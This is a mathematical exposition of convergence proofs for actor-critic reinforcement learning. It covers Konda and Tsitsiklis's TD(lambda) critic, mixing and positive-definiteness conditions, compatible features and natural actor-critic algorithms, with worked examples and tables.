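The actor needs a value for each action, so this critic estimates $Q_\theta(s,a)$ instead of the state value. The estimate is $\phi_\theta(s,a)^\top w$, where the features describe a state-action pair and may change with the policy. The simplest choice of feature vector is the score, $\psi_\theta(s,a)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)$, which has one component for each actor parameter. (The features must at least be able to reproduce the score if the actor is to follow the true gradient.)

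Write $c_k$ for the cost at step $k$ and $\phi_k$ for $\phi_{\theta_k}(s_k,a_k)$. At each step the critic makes two updates with the same step size:

$$\hat J_{k+1}=\hat J_k+\alpha_k\,(c_{k+1}-\hat J_k),\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k+\alpha_k\,\delta_k\,z_k,$$

$$\delta_k=c_k-\hat J_k+\phi_{\theta_k}(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})^\top w_k-\phi_k^\top w_k.$$

Apart from the change from rewards to costs, $\hat J_k$ and $\delta_k$ are as before. The new element is the eligibility trace $z_k$, which passes each temporal difference $\delta_k$ back to the pairs that came before it. In the TD($\lambda$) critic, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the trace decays:

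$$z_{k+1}=\lambda z_k+\phi_{\theta_k}(s_{k+1},a_{k+1}).$$

With $\lambda=0.9$, a pair visited ten steps ago still has about 35% of its original weight. The TD(1) critic sums features without decay until the process returns to a fixed state $s^*$, then restarts the sum, so a cost 50 steps after the last visit to $s^*$ counts in full towards every pair visited since then. TD(1) estimates are noisier, but they avoid an error that TD($\lambda$) introduces when the features cannot represent the true values.

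Because the features depend on $\theta$, the same $w$ gives a different estimate after the actor moves. The trace also contains features from earlier policies. Konda and Tsitsiklis assume that the features change smoothly with $\theta$ at a bounded rate, so both effects are small when the actor moves slowly.

### The average matrix and vector

The update of $w$ is linear in $w$. Suppose $\theta$ is fixed and $\hat J$ has reached $J(\theta)$. Averaged over the long run, the update direction is $h(\theta)-G(\theta)w$, so the critic's limit solves

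$$G(\theta)\,w^*(\theta)=h(\theta).$$

(In the notation used for the simpler critic above, $G(\theta)=-A_\theta$ and $h(\theta)=b_\theta$.) For the TD(1) critic the two averages have a familiar form:

$$G(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi_\theta\phi_\theta^\top],\qquad h(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\phi_\theta\,Q_\theta],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ averages over state-action pairs in proportion to how often the policy visits them. These are the equations of least-squares regression, so $w^*(\theta)$ gives the best linear fit to $Q_\theta$ on the pairs the policy actually visits.

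In the real algorithm $\hat J_k$ is still moving, so the proof treats it as one more component of the critic. That adds a row and a column to $G(\theta)$ and can spoil positive definiteness, the property that $x^\top Gx>0$ for every nonzero $x$. For example, the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\10&1\end{pmatrix}$$

has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but $x^\top Gx=-8$ at $x=(1,-1)$. Konda and Tsitsiklis measure the average cost in different units, multiplying $\hat J$ by a constant $L$. This divides the 10 by $L$, and any $L$ above 5 restores positive definiteness in the example. Their text says that $L$ should be small, but their proof takes it large, and large is correct.

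### Uniform mixing

The critic learns from one continuous run, so it matters how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For finite problems, Konda and Tsitsiklis require a state $s^*$, a number of steps $N$ and a constant $\epsilon_0>0$ such that, from any starting state and under any sequence of $N$ policies from the family, the expected number of visits to $s^*$ within $N$ steps is at least $\epsilon_0$. Then expected values approach their long-run averages at a geometric rate $\rho^k$, with the same $\rho<1$ for all $\theta$. They call the general version of this condition one of their most restrictive assumptions.

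Requiring each policy to mix is weaker than requiring all policies to mix at a single rate $\rho < 1$. For example, a policy might move between two rooms, leaving the current room with probability $q$ at each step. The process mixes for every $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, and the probability of being in each room approaches 1/2 with an error proportional to $(1-2q)^k$ after $k$ steps. An average stay lasts $1/q$ steps, which is 2 steps at $q=0.5$ and 200 steps at $q=0.005$. If changes in $\theta$ can bring $q$ arbitrarily close to zero, no single $\rho$ works for all policies, and the critic can spend an arbitrarily long time fitting one room before receiving data from the other.

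Konda's 2002 doctoral thesis, also called *Actor-Critic Algorithms*, gives a condition that is easier to check. In a finite problem, suppose that each action in each state either has probability zero under all policies or has at least some fixed positive probability under all of them. Then ordinary mixing for each policy implies uniform mixing.

Uniform mixing is also possible with infinitely many states. Konda and Tsitsiklis work through a stock-control problem in which a facility orders goods up to a random target level. The target is centred at $Ce^\theta/(1+e^\theta)$, which lies between 0 and $C$ for every $\theta$. When stock is far above $C$, the facility almost never orders, so demand runs the stock down. When there is a large backlog, one order is likely to clear it. As long as very large demands are exponentially rare, the stock returns to a moderate range at a rate that does not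 depend on $\theta$.

### Uniform positive definiteness

The critic also has to recover at a minimum speed in every direction of $w$. The condition on the features is that, for some $a>0$,

$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\phi_\theta^\top w\big)\ge a\,|w|^2\qquad\text{for all }w\text{ and all }\theta.$$

The condition uses the variance because adding a constant to every estimate leaves $\delta_k$ unchanged. A critic that learns from temporal differences therefore cannot learn the overall level of the estimates, and it cannot determine the weight on a combination of features that is constant. If no combination is constant, the variance is positive for each $\theta$, but the condition also rules out a variance that shrinks towards zero as $\theta$ changes.

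For the TD(1) critic this condition directly bounds $G(\theta)$ from below. For TD($\lambda$) the mixing speed matters as well. In the two-room process, take one feature that is $+1$ in one room and $-1$ in the other. Its variance is 1 for every $q$, but

$$G=\frac{2q}{1-\lambda(1-2q)}.$$

At $q=0.005$ this is about 0.01 when $\lambda$ is close to 0, 0.09 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 0.50 at $\lambda=0.99$. A slowly mixing policy thus slows the critic, and a longer trace offsets part of the slowdown but adds noise. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that $G(\theta)$ is uniformly positive definite for any fixed $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1, given uniform mixing and the variance condition.

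The score often fails the variance condition. In the stock-control problem, it has the slope of the target level, $Ce^\theta/(1+e^\theta)^2$, as a factor, and this slope goes to zero as $\theta \to \pm\infty$. Konda and Tsitsiklis suggest adding features where the score is close to zero. Here, dividing the score by the slope is enough, because it leaves a bounded feature whose variance does not go to zero.

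### The actor's speed and the factor Γ

The actor's update is

$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\beta_k\,\Gamma(w_k)\,\big(\phi_{k+1}^\top w_k\big)\,\psi_{k+1},$$

with both vectors evaluated at the new pair $(s_{k+1},a_{k+1})$ under the policy $\theta_k$. Write $H_k$ for the whole expression that $\beta_k$ multiplies. Relative to the critic's step size, the critic's target moves by about $(\beta_k/\alpha_k)|H_k|$ per step.

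If $|H_k|$ never exceeds a constant, $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$ makes this vanish, and Konda's thesis notes that for finite problems nothing more is necessary. With continuous states or actions, $H_k$ may occasionally be very large. Suppose the values of $|H_k|$ are independent and exceed $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, and let $\beta_k/\alpha_k=1/\log k$. Then $|H_k|$ exceeds $\log k$ with probability $1/k$. These probabilities add up to infinity, so $(\beta_k/\alpha_k)|H_k|$ exceeds 1 infinitely often, although the ratio goes to zero. Konda and Tsitsiklis therefore require

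$$\sum_k\Big(\frac{\beta_k}{\alpha_k}\Big)^d<\infty\quad\text{for some }d>0,$$

together with bounded moments of $H_k$. A ratio of $k^{-0.4}$ qualifies with $d=3$, while $1/\log k$ fails for every $d$.

The moments of $H_k$ raise a circularity. $H_k$ is proportional to $w_k$, so the actor is slow only if the critic is bounded, and the proof that the critic is bounded relies on a slow actor. The factor $\Gamma(w)$ breaks the circle by shrinking the actor's step when $w$ is large. Konda's thesis gives an example that equals 1 while $|w|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the components, is below a constant $C$, and is

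$$\Gamma(w)=\frac{1+C}{1+|w|_1}$$

beyond that. With $C=10$ and $|w|_1=1000$, the factor is about 0.011, and the actor moves as if $|w|_1$ were 11. In the thesis, $C$ represents the user's guess about the right size of the critic's parameters once the critic has converged.

The printed condition on $\Gamma$ requires $|w|\,\Gamma(w)$ to lie between two positive constants for every $w$. This is impossible at $w=0$, and the thesis's own example violates it there. Replacing $|w|$ with $1+|w|$ fixes the problem, and the proof still works.

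$\Gamma$ multiplies the actor's direction by a positive number. This changes the speed of the reduced equation but, unlike projection, does not move its resting points.

### The tracking theorem

Under these conditions, Konda and Tsitsiklis show that, with probability one, $w_k$ and $\hat J_k$ stay bounded and

$$|w_k-w^*(\theta_k)|\to0,\qquad|\hat J_k-J(\theta_k)|\to0.$$

Earlier work on tracking a changing target used constant step sizes. A learner with shrinking steps can follow an outside environment only if the environment slows down too, which is an unnatural assumption. In an actor-critic method, the user can make the actor slow down over time.

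The proof is in a companion paper by Konda and Tsitsiklis (2003), *Linear stochastic approximation driven by slowly varying Markov chains*, and covers any linear recursion of this kind. It first shows boundedness. Divide the run into windows of length $T$ on the critic's clock, and let $W_j$ be the size of the critic's parameters at the start of window $j$. Without noise, uniform positive definiteness shrinks the part of $w$ that depends on the starting point by a factor of at least $e^{-aT/2}$ over a late window. The constant vector $h(\theta)$ adds at most a fixed amount. With noise,

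$$W_{j+1}\le\big(e^{-aT/2}+\varepsilon_j\big)W_j+CT+\varepsilon_j,\qquad\varepsilon_j\to0,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Since the factor in front of $W_j$ ends up below 1, $W_j$ cannot grow without limit. For $T=10$ the factor $e^{-aT/2}$ is 0.29 if $a=0.25$ but 0.95 if $a=0.0099$. If $a$ could fall to zero, the argument would fail.

The hard part is showing that $\varepsilon_j\to0$ when successive errors are correlated and the policy is changing. The proof splits each error into pieces using the Poisson equation, the same type of equation that defines $Q_\theta$. One piece has mean zero given the past, another cancels against its neighbours when the errors are summed, and the rest are small because $w$ and $\theta$ change little in one step. Uniform mixing bounds the solution of the Poisson equation. In the two-room example, the solution has size $1/(2q)$, which is 100 at $q=0.005$ and grows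 without bound as $q$ approaches 0, so $q$ needs a positive lower limit.

Once the critic is bounded, the proof tracks the residual $G(\theta_k)w_k-h(\theta_k)$, where $w$ includes $\hat J$ as a component. In each window the residual shrinks by the same factor, apart from noise that averages out and a disturbance from the actor's motion of at most a constant times $(\beta_k/\alpha_k)|H_k|(1+|w_k|)$. The step-size condition sends that disturbance to zero, so the residual also goes to zero. The last step uses uniform positive definiteness again, because a small residual implies that $w_k$ is close to $w^*(\theta_k)$ only if $G(\theta_k)$ is not close to singular.

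### A policy that becomes nearly deterministic

The smallest possible example shows how easily the assumption on $G$ can fail. There is one state and there are two actions, which cost 0 and 1. The policy picks the cheaper first action with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the critic's only feature is the score, which is $1-p$ for the first action and $-p$ for the second. The score has mean zero, so

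$$G=p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),\qquad h=-p(1-p),\qquad w^*=-1.$$

$\theta$ affects how fast the critic learns, but not its limit, which is the cost difference between the actions. $G$ is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p=0.99$ or $p=0.01$, so the critic learns about 25 times more slowly when the policy is nearly deterministic. The critic needs samples of both actions to learn the difference between them, and a nearly deterministic policy rarely takes one of them.

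Whether the actor then moves too fast for the critic depends on the actor's update. The average step of the update above is $-\beta_k\Gamma(w)\,p(1-p)\,w$, which shrinks by the same factor, so in this example the critic still keeps up. This is less reliable in larger problems, where $\theta$ can keep moving in some directions and shift $w^*(\theta)$ in a direction in which the critic has nearly stopped. Konda's thesis also gives a variant, now usually called a natural actor-critic, that steps along $w$ itself. When minimizing a cost, its update is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\beta_k\Gamma(w_k)w_k$. The thesis allows this variant only if the score features meet the uniform condition. In the example they do not, and the actor no longer slows down.

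Suppose the critic starts with the wrong sign, at $w=1$, so the actor moves towards the expensive action. Take $\Gamma=1$, no noise, small steps and a constant timescale ratio $\tau$. Dividing the equation for $w$ by the equation for $p$ gives $dw/dp=\tau(1+w)/w$. Solving this shows that $w$ reaches zero, and the actor turns round, after $p$ has fallen by $(1-\ln2)/\tau\approx0.31/\tau$. If $p$ starts below that amount, the actor never turns round.

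| Starting $p$ | $G$ at the start | Ratio $\tau$ needed to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 307 |

A ratio of 10 is therefore plenty for a policy that starts undecided and too small for one that starts at $p=0.01$.

The critic can fail even when the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ grows without limit. With $\alpha_k=k^{-0.6}$, $\beta_k=1/k$ and a start at $p=0.01$ and $w=1$, the noiseless updates only lower $w$ to about 0.96, far from the solution $w=-1$. The actor shrinks $p$ roughly like $1/k$, so the critic's effective steps $\alpha_kp(1-p)$ have a finite sum. The policy converges to the wrong action even though both step sizes meet the Robbins-Monro conditions and $\beta_k/\alpha_k\to0$. The residual $Gw-h=p(1-p)(w+1)$ also goes to zero because $p$ does, so anyone who monitored only the residual would wrongly conclude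 that the critic had reached its solution.

The theorem excludes this case because uniform positive definiteness requires $p(1-p)\ge a$ for every $\theta$, and $p$ here can take any value between 0 and 1. It excludes most softmax policies (the usual generalisation to many actions) with unbounded parameters for the same reason. The restriction is awkward because the best policy in the example is the deterministic one with $p=1$.

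Better features cannot solve the problem. A feature with values $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ on the two actions has variance $p(1-p)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^2$, which goes to zero as $p$ does if the feature is bounded. Dividing the score by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ keeps the variance at 1, but the feature's value on the rare action is then about 10 at $p=0.01$ and grows without limit as $p$ falls. The critic would learn from rare, very large updates, which the boundedness conditions rule out.

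### Exploration floors and entropy terms

The remaining option is to restrict the policy. Clipping $\theta$ to $[-3,3]$ keeps $p$ between 0.047 and 0.953 and $G$ above 0.045, so the condition holds with a known $a$. But the clipped policy takes the expensive action at least 4.7% of the time.

Another option is to mix the policy with a uniformly random choice, so that every action keeps a minimum probability. By the result in Konda's thesis, this minimum also guarantees uniform mixing in finite problems. It does not by itself guarantee positive definiteness with score features, because as $\theta$ grows, the mixed policy stops changing with $\theta$ and its score goes to zero. A fixed feature, such as 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, avoids this problem. Its variance stays at least 0.0475 when each action has probability at least 0.05.

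*Finite Sample Analysis of Two-Time-Scale Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) uses a floor of this kind, an $\epsilon$-greedy step that gives each action a probability of at least $\epsilon_t$ in iteration $t$. In its experiment, which plots 10 runs, the runs without the floor almost always converged to a suboptimal policy, as the two-action example predicts for a natural actor-critic. Shrinking the floor over time to regain the lost performance also slows the critic's recovery, and the actor must be slow relative to this reduced speed. With $\alpha_k/\beta_k=k^{0.4}$ and a floor of $k^{-0.1}$, the effective ratio grows only like $k^{0.3}$.

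Many practical algorithms instead add an entropy term, a bonus for randomness, to the actor's objective. With weight $\eta$ on the entropy, the best policy in the example has $\theta=1/\eta$, which gives $p=0.88$ and $G=0.105$ when $\eta=0.5$. The natural actor's average motion becomes $\theta'=-w-\eta\theta$, so if $|w|$ never exceeds $B$, an actor that starts with $|\theta|$ below $B/\eta$ stays below it. The entropy term acts as a soft floor, but its strength depends on the scale of the costs. If the expensive action costs 10 instead of 1 and $\eta$ stays at 0.5, the best policy has $\theta=20$ and $G$ is about two billionths.

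## Checking that the actor follows the true gradient

By the tracking theorem, the critic gets close to its limit $w^*(\theta)$, but even at that limit it can estimate the values poorly. For example, a critic with 32 weights generally cannot reproduce the values of 120 state-action pairs. A convergence proof must therefore also show that the actor's average direction at $w^*(\theta)$ is the gradient of $J$. Konda and Tsitsiklis showed that this direction can be exact even when the value estimate is wrong, provided the critic has the right features. Sutton and colleagues found the same result independently.

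### The part of Q that matters

For two functions $A$ and $B$ of state-action pairs, define the inner product

$$\langle A,B\rangle_\theta=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\theta(s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)\,A(s,a)\,B(s,a).$$

With $\psi_\theta^i$ for the $i$-th component of the score $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the policy gradient theorem becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_i}=\langle Q_\theta,\psi_\theta^i\rangle_\theta.$$

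Two functions are orthogonal if their inner product is zero. Any $Q_\theta$ splits into a weighted sum of score components and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The weighted sum is the projection of $Q_\theta$ onto the scores, the combination of scores with the smallest mean squared distance from $Q_\theta$. The remainder contributes nothing to the gradient, so the critic only has to learn the projection, which has one weight per actor parameter.

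For example, take one state and three actions numbered $x=0,1,2$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta x}$ and costs 0, 0 and 3. At $\theta=0$ every action has probability 1/3 and the average cost is 1. The score is $x$ minus its mean.

| Action $x$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q$ (cost minus average cost) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Critic's estimate, $w=1.5$ | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
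| $Q$ minus estimate | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

The critic's only feature is the score, and its least-squares weight is $\mathbb{E}[Q\psi]/\mathbb{E}[\psi^2]=1/(2/3)=1.5$. The true gradient is the mean of $Q$ times the score, $(1+0+2)/3=1$. Replacing $Q$ with the critic's estimate gives $(1.5+0+1.5)/3=1$. Differentiating $J(\theta)=3e^{2\theta}/(1+e^\theta+e^{2\theta})$ at $\theta=0$ also gives 1.

The estimate is a poor value function because it ranks action 0 ahead of action 1, although both have zero cost. This error does not affect the actor's gradient, because a small change in $\theta$ moves probability between actions 0 and 2 and, to first order, does not change the probability of action 1. Only the difference between the values of actions 2 and 0 matters, and it is 3 in both rows. If the actor had a second parameter that raised only the probability of action 1, the critic would need a second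 feature.

Other features can give the actor a wrong direction. With the feature $(-1,2,-1)$, the best weight is $-0.5$ and the estimate is $(0.5,-1,0.5)$, which is the remainder left by the first critic. The actor's average direction is zero, although the true gradient is 1. With the feature $(-2,3,-1)$, the direction is about $-0.07$, so an actor that minimises cost moves towards the higher-cost action. A faster critic would not fix these errors, because they remain after the critic has converged.

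### Features that the actor dictates

Sutton and colleagues call a critic $\hat Q_w$ compatible with the policy if

$$\nabla_w\hat Q_w(s,a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a|s).$$

If $w$ also minimises the mean squared error over the states and actions the policy visits, the gradient formula holds exactly with $\hat Q_w$ in place of $Q_\theta$. According to a remark attributed to Tsitsiklis, a critic linear in the scores may be the only kind that satisfies the compatibility condition. The actor can still be nonlinear.

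For a softmax policy with action features $x(s,a)$, the compatible features are $x(s,a)-\sum_b\pi_\theta(b|s)\,x(s,b)$. Like all scores, they have mean zero under the policy in every state, so a compatible critic estimates the advantage, which compares actions within a state but doesn't show which states are better. Adding a baseline that depends only on the state to this estimate leaves the actor's average update direction unchanged.

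Konda and Tsitsiklis require only that the scores lie in the span of the critic's features, so the critic can have more features than the actor has parameters. In the example, a critic with both the score and $(-1,2,-1)$ as features reproduces $Q$ exactly and gives the same gradient. They conclude in their 1999 paper that the actor and critic parameterisations should not be chosen independently.

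*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) applies the result to policies that must treat all states in a group alike. Because such a policy cannot act on differences within a group, the compatible critic needs only one number for each group and action, which is the average of $Q$ over the group's states, weighted by how often the policy visits each one.

### The bias from a decaying trace

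The critic never observes $Q_\theta$, so it must find the projection by temporal-difference learning. The TD(1) critic's limit $w^*(\theta)$ solves the least-squares equations, which make the remainder $Q_\theta-\phi_\theta^\top w^*(\theta)$ orthogonal to every feature. Since the scores lie in the span of the features, the remainder is orthogonal to them too, and the actor's direction is the true gradient.

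A TD($\lambda$) critic with $\lambda<1$ only approximates the projection. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the actor's average direction is then $\nabla J(\theta)+\varepsilon(\lambda,\theta)$, where $|\varepsilon|\le C(1-\lambda)$ for all $\theta$.

The source of this bias is easy to see when the scores are the only features. In every state, a score averages to zero over the policy's actions, so the critic's estimate for the next state-action pair also averages to zero, whatever the next state is. Later costs therefore affect the critic only through the eligibility trace, which multiplies a cost $t$ steps away by $\lambda^t$, so $\lambda$ acts as a discount factor that is not in the original problem.

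Suppose action A costs 1 at once, while action B costs nothing at once and 2 at the next step. The policy picks B with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the state records the previous action. The average cost is $J=1+p$, with gradient $p(1-p)$. With the score as its only feature, the TD($\lambda$) critic gives the actor the direction

$$(2\lambda-1)\,p(1-p).$$

The bias has size $2(1-\lambda)p(1-p)$, which is proportional to $1-\lambda$, as in the general bound. At $\lambda=0.9$ the direction has the right sign and 80% of the right length. At $\lambda=0.4$ it has the wrong sign, and the actor learns to prefer the worse action, B.

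Adding a second feature that indicates whether the previous action was B removes the bias for every $\lambda$, because $Q$ is then a linear combination of the features. Konda and Tsitsiklis recommend extra features partly for this reason. They still expect a $\lambda$ smaller than 1 to work better in practice, because TD(1) is much noisier.

Many current algorithms use $\lambda$ in the actor's update. In generalised advantage estimation (*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, 2015), the actor uses a sum of observed TD errors, and the error $l$ steps ahead has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the resulting bias for PPO, a widely used actor-critic method that limits how far each update moves the policy. The critic's error at the current state acts as a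 baseline, so it adds no bias. Its errors at later states carry a factor $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ the actor uses observed returns, and the bias is zero for any fixed critic, compatible or not. Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor uses the critic's estimate even at $\lambda=1$, so it needs compatible features. The PPO result assumes data from the current policy and does not cover a critic fitted to the same trajectories.

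### Three parts of the actor's update

Suppose now that the features are right. What remains is to show that the noisy updates, computed with a critic that is still learning, reduce $J$. Write $B_k=\psi_{k+1}\phi_{k+1}^\top$ for the product of score and features at step $k$, $\bar B(\theta)$ for its long-run average under the policy $\theta$, and $u(w)=\Gamma(w)\,w$. The actor's update is $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\beta_kB_k\,u(w_k)$. Konda and Tsitsiklis split it as

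$$B_k\,u(w_k)=\Gamma(w^*_k)\big(\nabla J(\theta_k)+\varepsilon\big)+e^{(1)}_k+e^{(2)}_k,$$

$$e^{(1)}_k=\big(B_k-\bar B(\theta_k)\big)u(w_k),\qquad e^{(2)}_k=\bar B(\theta_k)\big(u(w_k)-u(w^*_k)\big),$$

where $w^*_k=w^*(\theta_k)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the TD($\lambda$) bias, which is zero for TD(1). The sampling error $e^{(1)}_k$ comes from using one state-action pair instead of the long-run average. The lag error $e^{(2)}_k$ comes from using the current critic instead of its limit.

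Because the second derivatives of $J$ are bounded, a Taylor expansion gives

$$J(\theta_{k+1})\le J(\theta_k)-\beta_k\Gamma(w^*_k)\,\nabla J\cdot(\nabla J+\varepsilon)-\beta_k\nabla J\cdot\big(e^{(1)}_k+e^{(2)}_k\big)+C\beta_k^2\,|B_k\,u(w_k)|^2.$$

The errors become negligible for different reasons.

- The lag error goes to zero by the tracking theorem, since $\bar B$ is bounded and $u$ is Lipschitz. This is the only place where the argument for the actor needs the actor to be slower than the critic.
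- The sampling error does not shrink, and at step one million it is typically as large as at step 1,000. But its long-run mean is zero and the weights $\beta_k$ have finite squares, so the sum $\sum_k\beta_k\nabla J\cdot e^{(1)}_k$ converges with probability one. The part of the sum that falls in a late window therefore goes to zero. As in the critic's proof, uniform mixing has to control the correlation between successive errors.
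- The last term has a finite sum, again because $\sum\beta_k^2<\infty$.

The rest of the proof is a descent argument. We first consider a TD(1) critic and divide the run into windows in which the actor's step sizes add up to about $T$. If $|\nabla J(\theta_k)|$ stayed above some $\epsilon>0$ from some step on, each late window would lower $J$ by at least about $gT\epsilon^2$, where $g$ is a positive lower bound on $\Gamma(w^*_k)$, and the errors would eventually be too small to offset this. $J$ would then fall without limit, which is impossible because the average cost is bounded. So $|\nabla J(\theta_k)|$ falls below every $\epsilon>0$ infinitely often.

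With a TD($\lambda$) critic, the guaranteed decrease is proportional to $|\nabla J|^2-C(1-\lambda)|\nabla J|$. This is positive only while $|\nabla J|$ exceeds $C(1-\lambda)$, so the argument cannot show that $|\nabla J|$ falls below that level.

Konda and Tsitsiklis's outline omits the factor $\Gamma(w^*_k)$ from the decrease. The omission is harmless, because $w^*(\theta)$ is bounded and so $g$ exists.

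### The theorem and its limits

Theorem 6.3 in the 2003 paper has two parts. Under the conditions on step sizes, policies, mixing and features:

1. With a TD(1) critic, $\liminf_k|\nabla J(\theta_k)|=0$ with probability one.
2. For any $\epsilon>0$ there is a $\lambda$ close enough to 1 that, with a TD($\lambda$) critic, $\liminf_k|\nabla J(\theta_k)|<\epsilon$ with probability one.

The limit inferior is the lowest level to which a sequence keeps returning. The sequence $1,\tfrac12,1,\tfrac13,1,\tfrac14,\dots$ has limit inferior zero but does not converge. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gradient comes close to zero infinitely often, but not that it stays there or that $\theta_k$ converges. The 1999 paper also states that the full limit is zero for TD(1) if $\theta_k$ stays bounded, but the 2003 theorem does not include this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026)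 summarises the theorem as convergence to a stationary point, which is a stronger claim.

The theorem does not guarantee a good final policy, because a gradient method can stop at a local optimum. Konda and Tsitsiklis write that one cannot expect more. The gradient can also be small when $\theta$ is not near an optimum. In their stock-control problem, the gradient contains the slope of the target level, which is close to zero whenever $|\theta|$ is large, even if that target is bad.

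The theorem gives no rate, and the descent argument would give one too slow to be useful. Suppose $J$ can fall by at most 1, $g=0.5$, $T=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. Each window lowers $J$ by 0.005, so the gradient must fall below 0.1 within 200 windows. With $\beta_k=1/k$, each window multiplies the step count by $e$, so 200 windows take about $10^{87}$ steps, even if we ignore the errors. Bounds on the number of samples come from other analyses.

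The theorem does not cover neural critics because the tracking proof requires an update that is linear in $w$. It allows a neural actor in principle, but the actor's scores are unlikely to meet the variance condition. For example, a softmax output layer with one bias per action violates it. Adding the same number to every bias leaves all probabilities unchanged, so the scores of the biases sum to zero and the critic cannot determine their weights uniquely. Removing one bias fixes this redundancy, but a large network can have many others.

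### Natural gradients and a state-value critic

The best weight vector for the compatible critic is also the natural gradient, $F(\theta)^{-1}\nabla J(\theta)$. Here $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\psi_\theta\psi_\theta^\top]$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the policy responds to each parameter. Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2009) show this in *Natural Actor–Critic Algorithms*, and it holds whatever baseline is subtracted from $Q$. In the three-action example, $F=2/3$ and $\nabla J=1$, so the natural gradient is 1.5, which equals the critic's weight.

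Unlike the ordinary gradient, the natural gradient gives the same policy update, to first order in the step size, however we parameterize the policy. Suppose we write $\theta=10\eta$ and use $\eta$ as the parameter. The ordinary gradient with respect to $\eta$ is 10, so a step of size $\beta$ moves $\theta$ by $100\beta$ instead of $\beta$. The natural gradient with respect to $\eta$ is 0.15, so the step moves $\theta$ by $1.5\beta$, the same as when $\theta$ is the parameter.

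Bhatnagar and colleagues analyse four algorithms, three of which use natural gradients. All four use a linear TD(0) critic for the state value, and the actor uses the TD error $\delta_k$, whereas Konda and Tsitsiklis's actor uses an estimate of $Q$. Algorithm 1 takes the ordinary step $\delta_k\psi_k$. Algorithm 2 multiplies that step by a running estimate of $F^{-1}$. Algorithm 3 learns compatible weights $w$ by regressing $\delta_k$ on the score and moves the actor along $w$. Algorithm 4 combines the ideas of Algorithms 2 and 3. Bhatnagar and colleagues count the computation in Algorithm 3 as quadratic in the number of policy parameters, but it is linear if one computes the scalar $\psi_k^\top w_k$ first.

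Compatible features do not make these algorithms exact, because the error now comes from the state-value critic. Write $\hat V_\theta(s)$ for the fitted value at the critic's limit, and $\bar V_\theta(s)$ for the expected value of one reward, minus the average, plus the fitted value of the next state. The actor's direction in Algorithm 1 is then

$$\nabla J(\theta)+\sum_s\mu_\theta(s)\big[\nabla\bar V_\theta(s)-\nabla\hat V_\theta(s)\big].$$

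In the example with the delayed cost, the extra term can reverse the actor's direction. If the critic gives both states the same value, $\delta_k$ contains only the immediate cost, and the direction is $-p(1-p)$ instead of $p(1-p)$. Giving the critic a feature for the previous action makes the fit exact and the extra term zero.

The convergence theorems for all four algorithms depend on this term. For any $\epsilon>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that, if the term stays below $\delta$ for every policy, $\theta_k$ converges with probability one to within $\epsilon$ of the set of local optima. This is stronger than a limit-inferior result, but the condition is hard to check because it involves gradients of unknown value functions. The theorems also don't include a convergence rate. The paper notes that the iterates could in principle stop at an unstable equilibrium, such as a saddle point, so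 the claim about local optima needs an additional condition on the noise.

The proofs use projection to keep $\theta$ bounded. Bhatnagar and colleagues explain that they could not apply Borkar and Meyn's rescaling test because both the stationary distribution and the critic's limit depend on $\theta$ in a complicated way. They ran their experiments without projection, and the parameters stayed bounded.

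The theorems for the three natural-gradient algorithms also need $F(\theta)$ to be invertible. It is singular in the paper's own experiments, although the paper takes invertibility to be clear. The test policies are softmax policies with a separate parameter vector for each action, so adding the same vector to all of them leaves the policy unchanged. This does limited harm in the experiments because every score is orthogonal to these redundant directions, so the updates never move along them. For Algorithms 2 and 4, the paper offers the sufficient condition that $(\psi^\top z)^2\ge c\,|z|^2$ for every vector $z$ and every state and action. This can never hold with two or more parameters, because some nonzero $z$ is always orthogonal to $\psi$.

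The experiments used randomly generated decision problems. The results below are average rewards on one fixed problem of each size, over 100 runs for the smaller problem and 20 for the larger.

| Algorithm | 30 states, 4 actions | 100 states, 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1: ordinary gradient | 1.592 | 0.764 |
| 2: natural, with Fisher estimate | 1.582 | 0.872 |
| 3: natural, with compatible weights | 1.597 | 0.918 |
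| 4: natural, with both | 1.570 | 0.871 |
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | 0.607 | 0.144 |
| Best possible policy | 1.618 | 1.170 |

On the larger problem, natural gradients gave higher rewards than the ordinary gradient, but all four algorithms earned much less than the best possible policy. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the TD error gives the actor a less noisy signal than an estimate of $Q$ does, which could partly explain the low scores of Konda and Tsitsiklis's algorithm. Bhatnagar and colleagues tuned the step sizes on these same problems and call the comparisons only suggestive.

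### Later proofs and other critics

Compatible features guarantee an exact gradient only if the critic's fit weights state-action pairs by how often the current policy visits them. If the critic in the three-action example learns from stored data in which the actions have frequencies 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, its weight becomes 1.33 instead of 1.5, and the actor's direction becomes 0.89 instead of 1. Algorithms that reuse old data have this problem in every state.

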